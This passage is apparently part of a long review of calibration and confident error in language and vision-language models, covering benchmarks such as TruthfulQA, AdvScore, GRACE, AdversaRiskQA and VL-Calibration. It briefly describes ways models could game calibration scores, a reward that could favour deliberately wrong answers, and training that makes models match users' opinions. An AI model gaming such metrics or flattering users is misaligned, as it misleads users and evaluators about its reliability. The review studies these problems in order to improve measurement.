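Accuracy and calibration have both improved, but they are only loosely related. Two models on the later leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51.

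A lower error also doesn't prove that a model expresses more doubt. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its root-mean-square error, because that error is at least as large as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The limit is 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for the most accurate model of November 2026, so the newer model may be as confident as GPT-4o was and right more often. For the model with an error of 20, the limit is 67%, so it must often report less than full confidence.

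In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (April 2025) noted that these two models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. Michael and colleagues' results suggest that o3's improvement may be partly because it tends to report lower confidence than other models. On easy questions, this tendency makes its calibration worse. On SciQ, o3 was right 98% of the time but reported 83% confidence, which gave it the largest calibration error of the 11 models.

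The choice of questions can affect measured calibration more than the choice of model. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026, which give root-mean-square calibration errors of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These two models did best on ConfidenceBench, with ECEs of 7 and 9 points. The exam's questions are far harder for them. Root-mean-square error is also never lower than ECE for the same answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

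Mistakes in the answer key also add to the measured error, because a correct answer given with justified confidence counts as a confident error when the key is wrong. According to the same entry, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding.

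### What later training does to calibration

An early Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), reported that models can give calibrated confidence when prompted suitably, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities.

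Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) as evidence that this training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Michael and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training rewards sounding sure if people prefer answers that sound sure. The training can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to the user's opinion.

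Later work complicates this account, partly because it measures confidence differently. Researchers usually judge base models by their token probabilities and assistants by the confidence they state as a number. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, studies from 2022 and 2023 found that the stated numbers of chat-trained models are sometimes better calibrated than their raw probabilities. Further training may therefore make token probabilities less reliable but leave stated confidence usable. Outsiders can't compare most leading models before and after this training, because the companies release neither the base models nor full token probabilities.

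Training models to reason has had mixed effects. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real probability of being right for reasoning models, and 0.48 for other models. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025) as finding that such training can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. These results are compatible because a model may give a sensible confidence estimate when asked for one, yet still answer an impossible question when not asked how sure it is.

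### The case for routine reporting

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that benchmarks should routinely publish a calibration score alongside their main score. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not equally useful if only one reports lower confidence on the answers it gets wrong. The score is easy to calculate because it needs only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most benchmarks already produce the mark. They want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in method.

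To show how rare calibration reporting is, they looked at the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gives results for dozens of benchmarks, but they found no calibration figures in any of them. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Scale Labs' leaderboard has a column for calibration error, but it is empty for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is listed with an accuracy of 46.12%. The leaderboard still ranks models by accuracy.

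Confident errors also harm research. Many researchers use one model to grade another's answers, write training examples or choose which data to keep. If that model is confidently wrong, its errors pass unnoticed into later results or models.

A model's stated confidence depends on the prompt, so the column might measure the wording of the request as much as the model. ConfidenceBench tells models that 25 means a random guess, while Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option on their multiple-choice sets, and either choice could shift the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge this sensitivity and call for standard prompts. Accuracy depends on the prompt too, and benchmarks still report it. But prompt sensitivity does mean that calibration figures from different benchmarks can't be compared, and it is a good reason to test several wordings and publish the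 spread.

The other serious objection is that developers will train models to the metric. ECE is especially easy to game, since a model can bring it close to zero by reporting the same confidence on every question. The Brier score is safer, because a model that lowers it on new questions by giving honest probabilities is doing what users want. But a developer could still train a model to report low confidence whenever a question resembles Humanity's Last Exam, which would improve its score there and teach it nothing about its own limits. Keeping the questions private makes this harder. Mixing easy and hard questions in one test also helps, because a model that is cautious about everything then scores poorly on the easy ones, as o3 did on SciQ.

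No reporting rule can yet handle long replies. A page of medical advice may be right in most places and wrong in one, and it has no single sequence of words whose probability an evaluator could read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this as an open research question, but want reporting to begin now on the short-answer, mathematics and coding tests where existing scores work.

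## Questions written or altered to make language models fail

A model's measured calibration depends heavily on the questions used, as the gap between ConfidenceBench and Humanity's Last Exam showed. Choosing questions because a model failed them affects both the accuracy and the confidence measured on the test.

### The selection effect

As the example of Model F showed, a model scores zero when a test builder keeps only the questions it got wrong. Other models score lower the more of those errors they share. Suppose Models J, K and M each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the builder keeps the 400 that J got wrong. Model K's errors are unrelated to J's, so K still gets about 60% right. Model M was trained on much the same text as J and fails 300 of the same questions, so it scores 25%. K and M were equally accurate on the full set, so the 35-point gap between them comes entirely from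 the errors M shares with J.

The builder's choice of which errors to keep also matters. Model F gave 40 of its 370 wrong answers at 90% confidence. One builder might keep all 370 errors and another only those 40. The last row below assumes that F knows the penalty is 1 and abstains when it is less than 50% sure.

| Model F's results | Test of all its errors | Test of its 90% errors |
|---|---|---|
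| Questions | 370 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Average confidence | 46% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Net score, with abstentions | −43 | −100 |

Accuracy is the same on both tests, but F had little confidence in its answers to most questions on the larger test and was confidently wrong on every question in the smaller one.

Critics can fairly object that a score on a filtered test measures resemblance to the filtering model. A human baseline partly answers this objection. If most people get the questions right, the questions are answerable, and a model that fails them has a weakness worth knowing about. But a human baseline does not remove K's advantage over M. To remove it, the builder needs fresh questions of the same kind, kept without first trying them on J. Even these may favour K somewhat, because the writer has learned from J's failures what to write.

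### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They tried the questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without first testing them on the model.

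The questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, a model repeats a superstition because it appears many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues analysed a different kind of error, in which a model invents a birthday because its training text lacks the fact.

People judged each answer separately for truth and for informativeness. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is truthful. A model that gave this answer to all 817 questions would score 100% for truth, ahead of the human participant's 94%, but would be useless. Combining the two judgements therefore measures performance better than truth alone. The middle column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

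| | True and informative | True but uninformative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with its best prompt | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Human participant | 87% | 7% | 6% |

GPT-3's truth score was 58%, the sum of the first two columns. Unlike accuracy, a truth score counts an uninformative reply the same as a right answer. If the three columns stand for right answers, abstentions and errors, the net scores are −21 for GPT-3 and +81 for the participant.

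Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with a harmless remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models did better partly because they gave uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness was no help, so this can't be the whole explanation. Most models scored below chance on that version, which suggests that something drew them towards the false options.

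Lin and colleagues also checked whether the filter had just found wording that confused GPT-3. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that wasn't used in the filtering, showed the same decline with size. Its training text resembled GPT-3's, so it is in the same position as Model M. Here the resemblance is part of the finding, because models that learn from similar text should repeat similar misconceptions.

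TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Most models in its main experiment had only learned to imitate text. Lin and colleagues expected further training to improve truthfulness more than extra size would. Newer models such as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, did score better, though still far below the human participant. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a high score today could partly come from memorization. A low score would still be informative, but questions chosen for GPT-3's errors may miss the misconceptions that current models repeat.

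### AdvScore and the human comparison

Researchers can measure this kind of ageing by having people and models answer the same questions. Sung's (2025) doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text*, includes two projects that compare people and models this way, one on accuracy and one on confidence.

The accuracy project is by Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, who propose a measure called AdvScore. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The probability that someone with skill *β* answers a question correctly is

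*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*))),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty and *γ* is its discriminability, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, *p* is 50%.

For each question, the margin *μ* is the probability of success for a skilled person minus that for a skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and the calculation uses the mean skill of those above-average members. The score is then

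AdvScore = *μ*/(1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

Here *δ* measures how much the estimated probabilities of success vary among expert humans, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity. The bonus *κ* rewards questions that separate strong from weak participants. They define *κ* with an integral, which simplifies to 1 − e^(−*γ*) for positive *γ*.

Suppose a skilled person has skill 1, a skilled model has skill 0 and a question has difficulty 0.5. If *γ* is 2, the person answers correctly 73% of the time and the model 27%. The margin between them is 0.46, and with a *δ* of 0.05 the AdvScore is about 0.82. If *γ* is only 0.1, as it might be for a badly written question, both probabilities are close to 50% and the score falls to about 0.03.

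Simple success rates don't include these adjustments. Sung describes a question about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, which 67% of people and 8% of models answered correctly. Its AdvScore is only 0.188, because the painted sky has several colours and the experts disagreed. However, the formula penalises ambiguity only when people outperform models. A question about which country has the largest desalination plant has a margin of −0.192 and an AdvScore of −0.331. It would have scored −0.380 without expert disagreement, so its ambiguity brought it closer to counting as adversarial.

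Sung and colleagues compared four question sets, using ten models released up to 2024:

| Question set | Content | Margin *μ* | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | New trivia questions by expert writers | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Older adversarial trivia | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge needing two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

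FM2 and Bamboogle have scored below zero since 2022, which means that their questions, though written to defeat models, are now easier for models than for people. TrickMe had the highest score against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. AdvQA's score fell least. Its writers could see how several models answered while they worked, and editors and players then cut the 399 submitted questions to 182.

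The ranking depends partly on which people answered the questions. Bamboogle's human answers came from online crowdworkers, while AdvQA's came from crowdworkers and teams of trivia experts. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea" and GPT-4 named James Cameron. A panel of film enthusiasts would presumably have raised the margin. The organisers also gave prizes to the writers with the highest AdvScores, so AdvQA was unlikely to do badly on that measure.

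AdvScore uses only right and wrong answers, so it can't separate ignorant guesses from confident errors. Sung and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a measure of calibration.

### GRACE

The confidence project, *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), is a trivia contest with 243 questions. Each question has at least five sentences of clues to a single answer, ordered from hard to easy. A moderator reads the clues aloud, and either team can press a buzzer and answer at any point. In one published example, GPT-4o answers too early and loses five points for a wrong answer, and the human team then earns ten for a right one. These scores give an error penalty of 0.5, so a team that cannot wait should answer when it is more than one-third sure. Waiting brings more clues but risks letting the other team answer first.

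After every sentence, the writers saw a guess and a confidence figure from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They were told to keep its guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and the organisers encouraged clues that produced confident wrong guesses. GRACE therefore selects partly for confident errors, as the 40-question test did with Model F. Sung and colleagues did not include GPT-3.5 in the six models they later scored, but two of the six, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also from OpenAI and may share some of its errors.

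Seventeen human teams and three models played 93 matches. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than the lower three-quarters of the human players for most of each question, yet those players usually had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. A ranking by accuracy would have hidden the players' advantage. To separate confidence from knowledge, the researchers had fifteen players write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, the players were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When their guess was wrong, the models were usually more likely to buzz than the players were.

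Part of the models' disadvantage may come from the setup, which fixed each model's buzzing threshold in advance using data from ordinary trivia questions. Human players could notice that the clues were misleading and become more cautious, but the models couldn't adjust. The pattern also wasn't uniform, since GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject. All three models in the contest are now old, and the human players were experienced competitors.

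Sung and colleagues also propose a score, CalScore, that takes account of what people know at each clue:

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average over clues of (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c*).

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *g* is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, *h* is human success up to that clue, and *r* rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess at 90% confidence contributes −0.72 to the average when *h* is 0.2 and −0.18 when *h* is 0.8. The reasoning is that people are less likely to catch a false answer when they don't yet know the true one.

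Unlike an error penalty, this formula separates Model A from Model B. With *h* at zero, the average of *g* × *c* is −0.125 for A, the guesser, and −0.475 for B, the confident one. But a well-calibrated model can raise its score by overstating its confidence. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected contribution is proportional to *c*(2*p* − 1), so a model that is 70% likely to be right scores highest at 100% confidence. CalScore therefore measures a mixture of accuracy and confidence.

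The human adjustment increased the error of all six models. GPT-4's error rose only from 0.584 to 0.588, while that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 0.790 to 0.881. Sung and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reveals errors that other measures miss. Some of the increase probably comes from how the adjustment weights clues. Models tend to be wrong on early clues and right on late ones, and late clues get less weight because more people have answered by then. A person who guessed in the same pattern would also score worse after the adjustment.

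### False premises in health, finance and law

Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) made the questions in *AdversaRiskQA* adversarial by planting false statements in them. They collected facts from a medical fact-checking dataset, finance textbooks and a legal question-and-answer site, used GPT-5 to produce false versions, and checked the results by hand. The benchmark has 200 prompts about health and 100 each about finance and law. Each prompt opens with a confident falsehood, such as "As we know, the human body has 106 bones", followed by a question, in this case which bone is the longest. They chose this opening because earlier work had found that falsehoods mislead models more often after "As we know" than after "I think".

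A response succeeds if it would make a reader realise that the premise is false. Naming the femur answers the question correctly but leaves the wrong number of bones uncorrected. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B did this, and its reply failed even though a separate fact-check found all seven of its facts correct. GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample.

A failure doesn't prove that the model believed the falsehood. Every model was instructed to limit its answers to essential information, and some of the false premises had little to do with the question. One prompt makes a false claim about the cash-to-revenue ratio and then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. None of the six models corrected the claim, but some may have recognised the error and not mentioned it because nobody had asked about it.

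The headline result is an accuracy of 94.7% for Qwen3 80B, ahead of GPT-5's 91.4%. Szelestey and colleagues state that this figure excludes meaningless responses. If any model returned an empty reply, repeated the prompt or produced stray formatting instructions, they removed that question for all six models. This eliminated 175 of the 400 questions, including more than half of those about health. When they kept every question and counted unusable replies as failures, Qwen3 80B scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.2%. All these figures are averages over six subsets of the questions. The underlying counts, which follow from the published percentages, show what happened:

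| | Corrected the premise | Left it uncorrected | Gave no usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B | 291 | 15 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 359 | 41 | 0 |

The headline figure of 94.7% is close to Qwen3 80B's attempted accuracy of 95% (291 out of 306). It is a reasonable measure of how well the model handles false premises when it replies, but it leaves out empty replies, which are also failures for someone asking about a medicine. Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety filters caused some of the unusable replies, since many of the prompts concerned police powers, pregnancy or medical treatment.

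If unusable replies count as abstentions, GPT-5 scores higher until the penalty for an uncorrected premise exceeds about 2.6. Counting them this way favors Qwen3 80B, because a reply that repeats the prompt also repeats the falsehood. The phrase "As we know" expresses the user's confidence, and the benchmark didn't record the models' confidence, so the 15 and 41 failures could include both hesitant and certain answers.

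### When confidence changes and accuracy does not

Robustness tests usually compare a model's accuracy before and after someone alters its inputs. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) found that image classifiers can keep the same predictions while their confidence becomes badly misleading. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* confirms that confidence can also shift while answers stay the same in newer models that answer questions about images.

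A test that reported only accuracy would not show the damage in such cases. If Model F's 90% and 30% confidence labels were swapped, it would still get 630 of 1,000 questions right. But a user who trusted only the answers labeled 90% would find 70% of them wrong, up from 10%.

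## Confident error in vision and vision-language models

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories and gives its choice a probability. Researchers ran adversarial tests on classifiers long before chatbots could read pictures, and some of those tests used unaltered images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs that a standard classifier got wrong.

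### Photographs kept because a classifier failed

According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the builders collected photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, then ran the ResNet-50 classifier on each one. They deleted a photograph if ResNet-50's first choice matched the tag or was wrong with low confidence. They also removed pictures of several objects by hand. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) gives a different confidence rule, which kept a photograph only if the classifier assigned the right category a probability below 15%.

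The two rules admit different errors. Suppose the classifier is given a photograph of a dragonfly and assigns 20% to "banana", its first choice, and 5% to "dragonfly". The 15% rule keeps this photograph, while a rule against hesitant mistakes removes it. ImageNet-A is therefore a collection of confident errors if it was built with the rule against hesitant mistakes, but a mixture of confident and hesitant ones if it was built with the 15% rule.

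ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A by design, but other classifiers did poorly too. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* reports that mainstream classifiers did even worse on ImageNet-A than on other robustness tests, including one with unusual backgrounds and camera angles. Classifiers trained on the same images as ResNet-50 probably share many of its errors, as Model M shared Model J's.

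Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration error and a version of the risk-coverage curve that plots accuracy instead of risk. If a model gets every answer wrong, the curve is flat at zero and the calibration error depends only on the model's confidence. Both measures are therefore more informative for classifiers that were not used in the filtering.

In one example, a classifier labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed its colours. This suggests that a confident error can come from an image's colours.

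### Equal accuracy, opposite confidence

A vision-language model answers a written question about a picture. It can draw on the picture or on what its training text suggests is usually true. Asked what colour the banana in a photograph is, it can answer "yellow" without using the photograph, and will generally be right. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some parts of these networks attend up to five times more strongly to text than to the image. It also cites work in which a model's answers hardly changed when a blank image replaced the picture.

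Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M has about half a billion. Each model captioned 2,000 photographs from the COCO dataset and answered 2,000 short questions about pictures from the VQAv2 dataset.

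| | COCO accuracy | COCO ECE | VQAv2 accuracy | VQAv2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.1% | 0.087 | 55.6% | 0.443 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 92.2% | 0.431 | 47.8% | 0.228 |

On COCO, Qwen and SmolVLM2 differed in accuracy by only about a point. Qwen gave every caption a confidence above 90%, while SmolVLM2's confidence was mostly between 37% and 63%, which made it badly underconfident. On VQAv2, Qwen's accuracy fell by more than 35 points, but its average confidence was still 99.9%. It behaved like Model B, giving 888 wrong answers with near-total confidence. A user who accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would have accepted all 888 and rejected most of SmolVLM2's captions.

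These confidence figures have serious weaknesses. Erol used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A caption can continue in many ways at each word, so its tokens often have low probabilities even if the description is right, which probably explains part of SmolVLM2's underconfidence. Qwen's figures have the opposite problem. Its average confidence on COCO works out at about 99.8% per token, which would give a whole ten-token caption a probability of 98%. That is hard to believe when a photograph can be described in many ways. Erol accepts that the VQAv2 figure may partly be an artefact of short answers, but argues that a constant confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept, whatever its cause.

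The captions' accuracy is also doubtful, because a caption only had to share one content word with the reference to count as correct. If a stricter grader had accepted only half of each model's captions, SmolVLM2's average confidence of about 49% would have matched its accuracy, and Qwen's ECE would have risen to about 0.5. The VQAv2 result is more reliable, although its grader was also lenient.

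Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, provide a cleaner comparison because they asked models to state their confidence. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 49.9%, but their ECEs were 0.242 and 0.466. With those ECEs, average confidence could have been as high as 74% for o3 and 97% for Qwen. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration.

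Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same mathematical problems as pictures and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE was 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. Models solve fewer of these problems from pictures, so the increase partly reflects lower accuracy, but Qwen's confidence did not fall nearly as far as its accuracy. For o3, the two figures were close, at 0.075 and 0.088.

### Failing to see and assuming

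A model may answer a question about a picture wrongly because it failed to make out a detail, or because it gave the usual answer without relying on the picture. Erol tried to tell these failures apart by having GPT-4o classify 100 of each model's VQAv2 errors. Among the errors that fell into the three main categories, GPT-4o attributed about 20% of Qwen's and 4% of SmolVLM2's to assumptions about what such scenes usually contain. These percentages represent only about 11 and three errors, respectively. Erol also gave GPT-4o only the question, the right answer and the model's reply, so it could not check what was visible in the picture.

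Changing the picture gives better evidence. *HallusionBench* (2023) has 1,129 yes-or-no questions on 346 images, nearly half of them edited by hand. A model may get the same question with the original picture and with an edited one. Questions about things a model could already know, such as the contents of a table, also come in a version with no picture. Of the 155 table questions, 43 come without a picture, 43 with the original and 69 with an edited version. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, notes that contradictory pairs show whether a model answers consistently.

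Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each made up of an original and an edited version that reverses the right answer. A model that always gives the usual answer gets every original right and every edited version wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that picks between the two answers at random also averages 50%, but it gets both halves of a pair right about 25 times, while the first model never does. Scoring by pairs can therefore separate guessing from a fixed assumption without confidence figures. It can't show whether the model with the fixed assumption is confident, or whether it just says "yes" to everything.

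Erol's negation test shows how strongly a model can tend to answer "yes". It used pictures that SmolVLM2 and Qwen had both already handled correctly, then asked whether it was true that the thing the model had named was *not* in the image. SmolVLM2 answered "yes" in all 100 COCO cases, and Qwen did so in 14. On VQAv2 the figures were 98 and 51. SmolVLM2 had just named these things correctly, so a failure to recognise them is an unlikely explanation. It also wasn't generally worse than Qwen at negation, since it beat Qwen on two of the other three wordings used with VQAv2. It may have had trouble with the complicated phrasing of this question.

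*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an added leg. On average, they counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the three-legged birds or five-legged mammals right. It scored 2% on altered logos and 10% on altered flags. The researchers conclude that the models relied mostly on memorised knowledge.

A score near zero is good evidence of a systematic error, because a model that guessed between four legs and five would often be right. But a model would give the same wrong count whether it overlooked the extra leg or assumed the normal number. The models did slightly worse on birds, and the researchers suggest that thin legs may be harder to detect, so some of the errors may come from failing to see the leg. Counting how many errors match the normal number would show whether the models were giving the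 familiar answer, but not why. A stronger test would add a leg that people can easily see and ask the model about that leg separately.

### Comparing the picture with a black one

If a model's response stays the same when the image is removed, the image probably contributed little. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used this idea to build a separate confidence estimator. They ran each question through a model twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would start answering. They trained a small program called a probe to predict from the real-image state whether the answer would be right.

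Part of the training penalises the probe for being as confident with the black image as with the real one. For each question the model answered correctly, this penalty is

max(0, *γ* − (*c*ᵣ − *c*ᵦ)),

where *c*ᵣ is the probe's confidence with the real image, *c*ᵦ is its confidence with the black one and *γ* is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If *γ* is 0.2 and the two figures are 70% and 60%, the penalty is 0.1. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

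On 30,514 test questions and five open models, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79 and an average ECE of 0.07. Using the models' stated confidence instead gave an average AUROC of 0.66 and an average ECE of 0.28, and nearly all the stated values were above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. Most of the improvement comes from reading the models' internal state, since a probe trained without the black image reached an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.09. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute the remaining two points of AUROC mainly to the comparison with the black image. Removing only that comparison from their method lowered AUROC by 3.3 points, so its benefit is probably about two or three points, which is useful but modest.

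The method predicts whether an answer is right but doesn't directly measure whether the answer came from the picture. The penalty applies to every correct answer, including those the model would have got right from the question alone. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the gap between the two internal states a proxy that is necessary but not sufficient for reliance on the picture. A model's internal state could change because the image was blacked out, while its answer still came from patterns learned in training. Outsiders also can't use the method on models such as GPT or Gemini, because it requires access to their internal states.

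### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Accuracy can also overstate how much a model took from a document it was given. *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging about 41 pages. Models must answer each question and cite the paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers but 59 when the citation also had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest combined score of the 20 models, 76, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5.

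The fall of 28 points is strong evidence that GPT-5.4's good answers often come with wrong citations, but the share of answers that were right and badly sourced may not be exactly 28%. *CiteVQA* grades answers from 0 to 5, where 3 already allows minor errors, so some of the 87.1 may consist of partial marks. A model that gives a wrong citation may also have read the right passage and then failed to locate it, rather than answered from memory. Locating the passage is evidently hard, since Qwen3-VL-235B found even the right page less than 58% of the time, compared with over 87% for the Gemini 3 series.

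An automated process using Gemini 3.0 Flash built the questions and their evidence. It removed each document in turn and marked it as essential only if the model could no longer answer. This makes the questions harder to answer from general knowledge, at least for that model. It could also favour Gemini models, if they tend to choose the same passage as Gemini 3.0 Flash when several would do.

For a lawyer or an auditor, a right answer with a false citation is nearly as troublesome as a wrong answer, because they can't verify it. The combined score reflects this by giving such an answer no credit, but like accuracy, it doesn't penalize guessing. A correct answer also earns nothing if the model admits it can't find the source, so the model loses nothing by citing a passage at random.

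### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence figure doesn't reveal whether a model doubts what it saw or how it reasoned. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to report the two separately. The model first describes the picture, then reasons towards an answer, and finally rates each part from 0 to 10. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean,

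*c* = 2*vr*/(*v* + *r*),

where *v* is visual confidence and *r* is reasoning confidence. If a model is 20% sure of what it saw and 90% sure of its reasoning, the overall figure is 33%. An ordinary average would give 55%, which is too high for sound reasoning about a picture the model may have misread.

Training needs a target for visual confidence, but the data have no labels for whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate one by hiding a random 80% of the image and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combine this with a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, since a model may use the picture and still be torn between two readings of it. The result, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the target *s*. With *z* equal to 1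 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − 2(*c* − *z*)² − 0.4(*v* − *s*)².

Leaving out the last term, a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.62, and one at 20% scores −0.08.

The reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* honestly, the first two terms average *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A model that is 40% sure would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report no confidence in its reasoning, which scores 0. With a weight of 1 on the middle term instead of 2, the average would be *p*², and the model would always do best to give its most likely answer. The trained models don't seem to have exploited this flaw, since their accuracy rose on all thirteen benchmarks.

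The table gives averages over those benchmarks for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The earlier method, RLCR, rewards the model for accuracy and for a single well-calibrated confidence estimate.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| 4B, strongest earlier method (RLCR) | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
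| 8B, before training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| 8B, strongest earlier method (RLCR) | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The comparison with the untrained models overstates how much the method improves calibration, because a 21-point gain in accuracy by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. RLCR is a fairer baseline, since its accuracy is within three points of VL-Calibration's, and VL-Calibration still has clearly better ECE and AUROC. The improvement came with the visual target and a related change that penalises doubtful visual words more heavily. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence into two figures but left out the visual target, ECE was 0.164 and AUROC was 0.682, about the same as for RLCR.

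Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematical problems that depend on them. The original 4B model reported 70% confidence on average without the images, compared with 93% with them. RLCR lowered the figure without images to 53%, and VL-Calibration lowered it to 22%, while confidence with images was 83%. This test resembles the blind comparison above, but a missing image is easy to notice. A model might learn to report doubt when there is no image and still be confident about an image it has misread.

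Xiao and colleagues therefore also checked descriptions by hand. The original model gave high visual confidence to both right and wrong descriptions, while the trained model gave much lower confidence to the wrong ones. In another hand-checked sample of 1,000 responses, they sorted the trained model's wrong answers with overall confidence above 40% by cause. Most involved visual hallucination, in which the model confidently described something absent or misread what was there. Others came from faulty reasoning or from relying on what is usually true. The most common cause of confidence below 50% in right answers was an ambiguous visual detail.

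The 40% threshold is low for an analysis of overconfidence. A wrong answer given with 45% confidence is not a useful example of confident error, and the same confidence would count as underconfidence if the answer were right. The analysis supports the view that misreading pictures is a major source of error in these models, but a threshold of 80% or 90% would have made it more informative about confident error.

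### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

Xiao and colleagues' scores compare confidence with results, but they don't show whether a model used its own description and reasoning to set its confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) on the same Qwen3-VL models, before and after VL-Calibration.

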